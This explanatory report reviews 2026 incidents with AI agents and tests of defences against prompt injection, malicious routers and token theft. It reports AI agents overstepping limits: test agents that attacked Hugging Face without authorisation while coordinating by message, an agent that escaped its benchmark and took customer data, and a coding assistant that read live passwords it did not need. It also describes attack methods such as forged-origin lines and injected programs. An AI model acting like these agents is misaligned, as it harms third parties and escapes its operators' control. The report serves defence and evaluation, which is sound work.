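The FBI says in its alert that attackers have used ARTEX since at least August 2026 against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors. In some cases, they gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that these were the fastest cases. According to Cybernews, the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and contains no new incidents, so it gives those reports official support but adds little independent evidence. Microsoft had already published the three-hour figure on 21 October.

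Microsoft's figure came from its investigation of Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The group compromised ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that customers connect to their Microsoft 365 accounts, and used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within Microsoft's cloud. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that the attack "gave access to" all of these tenants. But the outlet's earlier article, *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, quotes Microsoft as saying that the group attempted to sign in and that most of its targeting failed. Microsoft adds that even a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone copied customer data.

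| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, through ConnectWise | More than 2,250 | At least 162 |
| Vapor Panda, over 11 days | More than 200 | At least 9 |
| Key thefts in the notes that Amazon captured | Hundreds | No figure |

The figure of 162 comes from the security company Huntress, as reported in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. If all 162 were among the 2,250, about 7% of the attempts led to a confirmed break-in. For Vapor Panda, which the security company CrowdStrike links to China, the confirmed share is at most 4.5%. The actual success rates could be higher, because investigators do not see every victim. The 4.5% also counts only the nine organisations in which CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in, whereas The Vanguard USA has reported that Vapor Panda breached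 about 140 targets.

Low success rates can still produce many victims when each attempt takes little effort. Suppose a team working by hand attacks 50 organisations and breaks into 20% of them. It has 10 victims. If a team using agents attacks 2,000 organisations and breaks into 5%, it has 100 victims.

The clearest harm to individuals came from attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which thieves took the personal data of about 67,000 people. IBTimes Australia reports that the institutions lacked basic protections such as two-factor authentication. In another case, which Columbus Post attributes to the internet company Cloudflare, attackers had a token that gave access to a whole account from any address, with no rate limit. They used it to request about 400 database copies in one hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any request succeeded.

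By late November, Microsoft had seen six groups use ARTEX, some state-sponsored and others seeking money. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's conclusion that the program introduces no new attack techniques. Its rapid retries and sudden bursts of varied requests also stand out in a victim's logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that later ones may be harder to detect. A human operator still steered Vapor Panda's agents at important points. So far, attackers in these campaigns have used capable agents to carry out familiar attacks faster and to run more of them at once.

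### Agents that attacked during tests

An agent can also attack a working system without a criminal directing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had authorised the attack. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both published reports in August. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, and agents exchanged messages with one another.

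The incident matters for connected agents because one agent's discovery or plan can influence many others through messages. An owner who had tested each agent alone would not have seen this. Monitoring therefore has to cover the messages between agents as well as the tools each one calls.

It is less clear how much of the attack the contact caused. The 58% share suggests that the idea spread between agents, but agents with similar models and tasks might have reached it on their own. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by repeating the test with some agents that can exchange messages and others that cannot. The remaining 500 or so agents did not join the attack, so contact did not determine what each agent did. These agents were also taking a test of hacking skill, whereas an ordinary business agent, such as one that handles refunds, has neither that task nor those tools.

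In a smaller case, WorkOS, which makes login software, confirmed on 6 November 2026 that a security researcher's agent had broken into one of its internal sales applications and obtained customer data. The researcher had been running ARTEX in a benchmark test when the agent left its test environment. The researcher confirmed deleting the data without sharing it further. WorkOS acknowledged that its own security failings had led to the breach and delayed its detection of the unauthorised API requests.

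WorkOS responded by blocking access from the internet to all the tools it had built for internal use. The retailer could take the same precaution with its refunds agent, which only its own assistant needs to reach. This kind of block works equally well against criminals and other people's misdirected agents.

### A password file sent to a model provider

On 22 November 2026 the technology site TechRadar reported an accident that involved no attacker. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review. In ten sessions, the assistant read far more of the machine's settings than it needed, including live passwords and tokens for a personnel system.

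The data left the organisation through the model API, because the assistant's requests include the files it has read. If an outside company runs the model, the assistant sends that company any file it reads on the user's machine. The connection may be encrypted and the API key valid, so no login check fails. An owner can prevent the leak by keeping passwords out of files the assistant can open, or by removing passwords from requests before the requests leave the machine.

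Such accidents are likely to recur, because a correction made in one session does not affect the next unless the surrounding software saves it and supplies it to the model again. An assistant told on Monday not to open the password file may therefore open it on Tuesday. An access restriction on the file itself would still apply in the new session.

Sending a password to a model provider is less serious than losing it to a thief, because the provider has no obvious reason to use it. But the provider may store the text for a time, and the owner can't easily confirm that nobody has read it, so replacing the password is safest. The story comes from a security vendor, apparently NordLayer, which has an interest in publicising such leaks. According to the headline, the assistant admitted the leak, but that is weak evidence by itself, since a model can produce a convincing account of something it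 did not do. A log of the requests that left the machine would be much stronger evidence.

### How common such incidents are

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. A rate needs two numbers:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ (number of agents in use × time in use)

A list of incidents gives only a partial count of the incidents that occur, and it doesn't show how many agents are in use. Even an organisation that keeps good records usually knows only how many agents it runs itself, and there is no public register of the rest.

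The number of incidents made public is not enough to work out how common incidents are. Suppose that 20 become public in a year. If 1 million organisations run connected agents and every incident becomes public, 0.002% of those organisations suffer one each year. If only 10,000 organisations run such agents and one incident in 50 becomes public, the rate is 10%, which is 5,000 times as high.

The number of incidents is uncertain. The Salesloft Drift case could count as one incident, because thieves stole the tokens from one company, or as more than 700, because that many customers may have lost data. Several companies and the FBI have described overlapping events in the ARTEX campaigns, so a tally of reports would include some attacks several times. Large thefts by criminals also receive more attention than less noticeable accidents. The coding assistant's ten sessions might never have become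 public if a vendor had not taken an interest.

Trends are also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents are in use. If incidents double while the number of agents triples, the risk per agent falls by a third. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026), but attempts on decoys do not show that a larger share of owners of real systems suffered a loss.

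Surveys can help estimate how common incidents are, because they also count organisations that had none, but the estimate depends on who is surveyed and how the questions are worded. A security vendor that surveys its own customers may reach companies that are unusually worried about attacks, or that bought the product after suffering one. Asked about "any security incident involving an AI agent", one respondent may include a blocked attempt and another may count only a confirmed theft. Respondents also report only what they noticed. A company that keeps no record of its agents' tool calls can truthfully report no known incidents and so look safer than a competitor with good logs.

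Model providers could measure at least one kind of incident, the theft of API keys, much better. A provider knows how many keys are active and how many it cancels after a confirmed theft. If it had 2 million active keys and cancelled 4,000 stolen ones in a quarter, the rate would be 0.2%. The rate would not include thefts that nobody noticed, but publishing it in the same form every quarter would show whether known thefts were growing faster than the use of the provider's models.

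## Tests of the defences

A defence has to stop attacks and still let the agent do its job. Nobody can manipulate an agent that refuses every request, but such an agent is useless. A good test therefore measures both the attack success rate and task success, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Some of the main tests report only one of these measures, and designers have often tested their own defences.

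### A router in protected hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a third-party router that decrypts traffic only inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the machine's own operator cannot read or change. The operator still handles logins, provider accounts and billing outside the enclave. For the retailer's refunds agent, AEGIS would work as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code of the small program that runs in the enclave. The retailer, or a coding agent working for it, reads the code, builds the program and records its fingerprint, a short value that changes if the program changes.
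2. When the refunds agent connects, a checking program on the retailer's side asks the enclave for proof of what it is running. The hardware signs a statement that contains the fingerprint.
3. If the two fingerprints match, the checking program sends the request. Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a list in its code, and returns the answer unchanged.

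AEGIS's designers tried four attacks on it and on an ordinary router. They rewrote a tool call, swapped a software package for a malicious one with a similar name, made such changes only under chosen conditions, and copied secrets from the traffic. All four worked on the ordinary router, but none worked on AEGIS. The designers assumed that the enclave hardware was sound, so they did not test attacks on it, although researchers have broken other enclaves.

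AEGIS adds little delay. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 3.7 came from the relay program and would also occur on an ordinary machine. A single model call takes about a second, and AEGIS would add about 57 milliseconds in total to the ten calls in the refund example. The delay was longer for large requests, at 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four.

The router's operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted message. Other researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns, and the operator is well placed to do so because it can collect examples from its own accounts. The protection also ends at the next service in the chain. One of the three services in the designers' tests was OpenRouter, which is itself a router and still received readable text.

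Customers must also trust the code in the enclave, since the hardware proves which program is running but not that the program does only what it should. The designers kept the code to 851 lines so that customers could check it. When the designers planted ten faults in it, OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging, but a malicious author would hide a fault more carefully than a tester might.

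The router's operator has to install AEGIS, and the operator's customers have to run the checking program. The model provider doesn't have to change anything. A dishonest operator has no reason to install AEGIS, but an honest one could use it to prove its honesty, and the retailer could then refuse to use any router without such proof.

### Answers signed by the provider

In the refund fraud, the router replaced the customer's card number in the model's answer. The refunds agent could detect the change if the provider signed each answer and the agent's software checked the signature before acting. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a scheme, called sign-c.

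The main difficulty is that honest routers also change answers, for example by reordering fields or removing spaces, and any such change would invalidate an ordinary signature. sign-c therefore signs only the parts that determine what the agent does: the name of each tool, the values passed to it and the reason the model stopped writing. It first puts these into a standard form so that harmless formatting changes don't invalidate the signature. The signature also covers the request and its place in the conversation, which prevents a router from reusing an old answer.

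A router could remove the signature, so the checking program on the retailer's side holds the provider's public key in advance and rejects any unsigned answer from that provider. The router can then either forward the genuine tool call or forward nothing, which the retailer would notice.

Luo and colleagues first attacked unprotected agents, using five models and 12 real bug fixes for Django, a program for building websites. When the router altered the answers, 69% of the fixes failed a hidden security check, compared with 10.5% without an attack. The share that passed the project's public tests fell only from 58% to 52%, so a developer who relied on those tests would often have missed the change. On a larger set of programming problems, the best software for detecting suspicious code caught only 30% of the altered answers.

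Luo and colleagues then tested sign-c on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Sign-c reduced the success rate of the router's attacks from 74.6% to zero. With sign-c, the agent completed 80.9% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 87.2% with neither attack nor defence. A rejected answer can leave a task unfinished, so some loss is to be expected. The checks added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that typically took 18 seconds, and rejected none of 694 genuine answers.

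These results come from a prototype in which the researchers' own gateway signed the answers in place of a provider. The researchers tested reordered fields and changed spacing, but not routers that convert answers from one provider's format to another's or reassemble an answer that arrives in pieces. Both practices are common, and either might cause sign-c to reject legitimate traffic. sign-c also does not sign the model's ordinary prose, so a router could still alter what the refunds agent tells the customer.

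Only the provider can adopt signing, not the retailer, but one provider could start with its own customers without waiting for the rest of the industry. Signing alone does not stop a router from reading the traffic. sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the text between the retailer and the provider's gateway, leaving only details such as the model's name readable.

### Narrower tokens for tools and outside callers

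Protected hardware and signed answers would not help if someone stole the refunds agent's access token and called the payment system directly. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identity, make its tokens expire quickly, and have it exchange a general token for one with narrower permissions before each sensitive action.

If the orders agent and the refunds agent have separate identities, each holds its own credentials. The retailer can then cancel one agent's credentials without stopping the other agent, and can see from its logs which agent made each call. BodySnatcher, the ServiceNow flaw, shows the danger of shared credentials, because every customer's installation used the same secret.

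Token exchange is an established OAuth technique. In the refund example, it could work like this:

1. The customer signs in, and the website receives a token that names her.
2. The assistant sends this token and its own credential to the retailer's authorisation server, and asks for a token that the refunds agent will accept.
3. The server checks that the assistant may request refunds for customers. It issues a new token that names the customer, the assistant acting for her and the refunds agent as the only recipient.
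4. The refunds agent exchanges that token for one that only the payment system accepts, limited to this order.
5. The payment system checks the recipient, the order, the amount and the expiry time before it pays.

The same check protects the refunds agent's own API. It rejects outside callers who don't have a token for that agent, and it stops signed-in customers from requesting refunds on other people's orders. Where a server uses authorisation, MCP's current rules already tie each token to that one server, but the retailer has to add the limits on orders and amounts itself.

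| | One long-lived token | Token from an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by | Payment system and order database | Payment system |
| Permits | Refunds of up to £100 on any order, to any card | One £40 refund to the original card |
| Lifetime | 90 days | 5 minutes |
| What a thief can do | Read orders and send money to himself | At most, complete the customer's own refund |

Suppose a thief with the long-lived token issues 20 refunds of £100 an hour for 12 hours before anyone notices. He takes £24,000. If the retailer shortens the token's lifetime to five minutes but changes nothing else, the thief has time for one or two refunds. With the narrow token he gets nothing, because the money goes back to the customer.

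Giving tokens a short lifetime offers little protection if the thief remains inside the agent's machine, since he can steal each new token as it arrives. Narrow limits on what each token permits still help, although he could misuse the token for every refund the agent handles. The authorisation server also becomes a more attractive target, because anyone who controls it can issue tokens for every agent.

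The limits also apply when an indirect prompt injection leads the agent to misuse its token. But a refund to the original card would still go through if someone falsely wrote in the delivery note that the kettle had arrived broken.

The tests by Luo, Han, Pirch and their colleagues did not measure how much losses fall when tokens expire sooner or grant fewer permissions. The case for such tokens rests on reasoning and on thefts such as the one from Drift's customers, in which stolen tokens worked for at least twelve days. A useful trial would run the same attacks on the same agents with broad and with narrow tokens, and record how much money was lost and how many legitimate refunds failed.

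The Frontier Model Forum lists identity as an open problem. According to its brief, standards such as OAuth are designed for predictable software and a single authenticated party, either a person or a machine. A refund involves a customer and two agents, and the model may choose an unexpected next step. Permissions that last for only one task also work poorly for recurring jobs. If the refunds agent processes returned parcels overnight, no customer is signed in, so there is no customer token to exchange. The retailer would need a standing permission for that job, with its own limits.

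### Labels on messages from other agents

An agent's software may be able to identify the sender of an A2A message from the login, but the model sees only the text that the software gives it. The software can add a label to that text giving the message's source. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han tested two such labels against the same kind of attack as in the earlier A2A experiment. The short label was one line stating that the message had arrived over A2A. The strong label named the sender and described the message as untrusted, and the agent's standing instructions explained the label.

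Han also tested a forgery in which the attacker added one line to claim that the message came directly from the user. Each figure in the table is the share of 100 runs, spread across five models, in which the model did not refuse.

| Agent program | No label | Short label | Strong label | Strong label, forged origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
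| hermes-agent | No figure | 72% | 34% | 52% |

The strong label also reduced successful thefts, from 73% to 18% on OpenClaw and from 68% to 2% on Claude Code. Han ran the unlabelled tests at a different time, which may explain part of these reductions. In a same-day comparison, agents with no label still did worse than agents with the short label, but the comparison did not include the strong label.

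The forged line undid much of this benefit on two of the three programs. On Claude Code, the failure rate rose from 13% to 52%, no better than with the short label under the same forgery. On OpenClaw, the forgery made no clear difference. Han attributes such differences between programs to everything else the software gives the model, including standing instructions and notes from earlier tasks, but the experiment cannot separate these causes.

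Notes in the agent's memory about past success could also override the label. In a smaller test with one model, such a note raised Claude Code's failure rate under the strong label from 10% to 80%.

Any organisation that runs an agent can add a label with almost no effort. Han also ran 480 harmless tasks and found that the strong label had a drawback, which varied with the program and the model. The label may still be worth using, but because it is only text, an attacker can contradict it with more text. Han concludes that proof of origin has to come from outside the text, through verified identities and signed messages. Even then, a signature would show that the courier's agent sent a message, but not that the courier still controlled the agent.

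### Protections borrowed from operating systems

An operating system lets people run programs they don't trust. It keeps users out of each other's files, limits what each program may open and records what happens. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that agents need the same protections. They treat the model like an untrusted user who may be tricked at any time, and expect the software around it to enforce the rules.

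The researchers tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. OpenClaw offers many functions, IronClaw prioritises security, and Nanobot keeps its code small. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. They used the recommended settings, including an optional sandbox for Nanobot. They attacked the agents by sending them messages or giving them a malicious skill, a package of instructions and tools.

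Before each attack, the researchers restored the machine to a clean state. Monitoring software in the operating system recorded which files the agent changed and which addresses it contacted, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

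| Protection under test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around the agent's files and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
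| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxes blocked most attacks on files and settings. These attacks all worked on OpenClaw, which had no sandbox by default, but only 2 of 15 worked on the other three agents. All four agents separated users poorly. In one attack, a user told the agent a secret, and all four agents revealed it when a second user asked. At the retailer, a shared assistant with this fault could show one customer another's address, however good its sandbox was.

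The test compares four different products, not one product with and without a given protection, so the sandbox may not explain the whole difference. IronClaw also has fewer functions, which is why four of the attacks did not apply to it. Pirch and colleagues did not measure task success or delay, so the results do not show how much useful work these protections prevent.

The main tests used Qwen3.5, an openly available model, but the researchers repeated them on two of the agents with other models. With OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw, which is unprotected, but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw, which is better protected. The researchers did not rewrite all the failed attacks to suit GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker would probably have succeeded more often against OpenClaw.

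### CaMeL and the separation of plan from data

A sandbox limits what a manipulated agent can reach. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead tries to stop untrusted data from changing the agent's plan. The model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted language. A separate interpreter then runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use.

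For a refund, the program might look up the order, read the amount and pay the card on the payment record. A request in a delivery note to pay another card is only data, so it cannot add a step to the program. If a card number from the note reached the payment step, the interpreter could block it under a rule that card numbers must come from the payment record. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a deterministic guarantee because it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack.

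The guarantee has limits. A false claim in a note, such as a report of damage, can still lead a correct program to the wrong result. Tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says, such as "do whatever the customer's email asks", are also hard to plan in advance.

Luo and colleagues measured how CaMeL affected task success when they compared defences on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6.

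| Kind of task | Neither attack nor defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Workplace | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 95.2% | 42.9% |
| Travel | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 87.2% | 37.9% |

Even without the travel tasks, the average falls from about 90% to 51%. These figures are not a reliable measure of how much CaMeL usually reduces task success, because they come from one model and from researchers who were testing a different defence of their own. CaMeL's score of zero on every travel task suggests that something in the set-up may have suited it badly. Part of the loss may also come from the attacks, because the researchers measured task success and attack success in the same runs.

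The attacks came from a malicious router, a threat CaMeL was not designed to stop. CaMeL initially reduced their success rate from 74.6% to 14.5%, but the rate rose to 50.1% when Luo and colleagues had the router insert its instruction into the program that CaMeL was about to run. This worked because CaMeL protects the plan from the data but not from whoever delivers the plan. Signed answers could close this gap, but the version of sign-c in the tests covered tool calls and would have to be extended to cover such programs.

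### Whether anyone can fix the problem in the model

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, argues that no one can fix these flaws in the model itself, given how models now work. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on checking other people's code for security problems, a use that the industry advertises. When they hid instructions in the code, the agents ran an attacker's commands on the user's machine despite their existing safeguards.

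AI Now argues that models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions because of their architecture, so further training will not remove the weakness. It says organisations can restrict what an agent does on its own but will struggle to solve the underlying problem. It also argues that human approval won't be enough, because people under time pressure tend to accept what the machine proposes. It therefore advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

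The Frontier Model Forum accepts part of the first step. Its brief says that research on prompt injection is still maturing and that security should not rely on detection alone. It recommends limits outside the model that no text can override, such as restricted tools, a sandbox and blocked network connections. It also suggests keeping model-based filters, because strict limits alone may make an agent less useful. The Forum's members sell the models that agents run on, so they benefit if customers believe the risk is manageable. But the retailer does not have to trust them, because it can check for itself whether the payment system refuses a forbidden card.

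The available tests support AI Now's claim that model-level defences are weak. In Han's experiment, two of the five models refused every attack under the strong label, but a single forged line made each of them fail in 10% of runs. An attacker who can keep trying could succeed even if the failure rate were much lower. Neither these results nor AI Now's one successful attack proves that no future model could separate data from instructions.

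The two sides agree more about limits outside the model than their conclusions suggest. AI Now advises against an agent that reads untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if other software acts on its output without checking it. The Forum's brief describes a similar proposal to stop any agent from having all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and external communication). According to the brief, this may help in higher-risk uses, but such restrictions can make an agent less useful. Both positions would allow an agent that can only summarise product reviews.

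The Forum and AI Now differ most over jobs that need the dangerous combination. The retailer's refunds agent can work within tight limits because a refund has a known order, amount and card. An agent that investigates unfamiliar code may have to run some of it, and a sandbox strict enough to make this safe may prevent the agent from finishing the job. The Forum's approach is therefore convincing for narrow, repetitive work. For open-ended work on critical systems, AI Now's caution is better supported until somebody shows that the limits hold and the agent remains useful.

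### Evidence and gaps by interface

| Interface | Failure | Defence | Quality of evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Router reads or alters traffic | Router in protected hardware | Moderate: working prototype, tested by its designers | Message sizes and timing, hardware flaws, further routers in the chain |
| Model API | Router alters tool calls | Answers signed by the provider | Moderate: five models, but the researchers' gateway did the signing | Adoption by providers, unsigned prose, format conversion |
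| Tool interface | Thief uses a stolen or overly broad token | Separate identities, short-lived tokens, token exchange | Weak: reasoning and past thefts, with no measured effect in the tests above | Unattended tasks, misuse within the token's limits |
| Agent's own API | Caller requests something he is not entitled to | Tokens that name the caller and limit the request | Weak: reasoning and published flaws | Long chains of agents, errors in the checks |
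| Agent-to-agent messages | Model trusts a hostile message | Label that states the origin | Moderate: 1,200 runs in the main experiment, one kind of attack | Forged origins, influence of memory |
| Whole system | Manipulated agent reaches files or other users' data | Sandbox and separation between users | Moderate for sandboxes, weak for separation: four products, no before-and-after test | Effect on task success, faults in separation |
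| Whole system | Untrusted data changes the agent's plan | CaMeL | Mixed: clear design, but large losses in one later comparison | Task success, false facts, altered programs |
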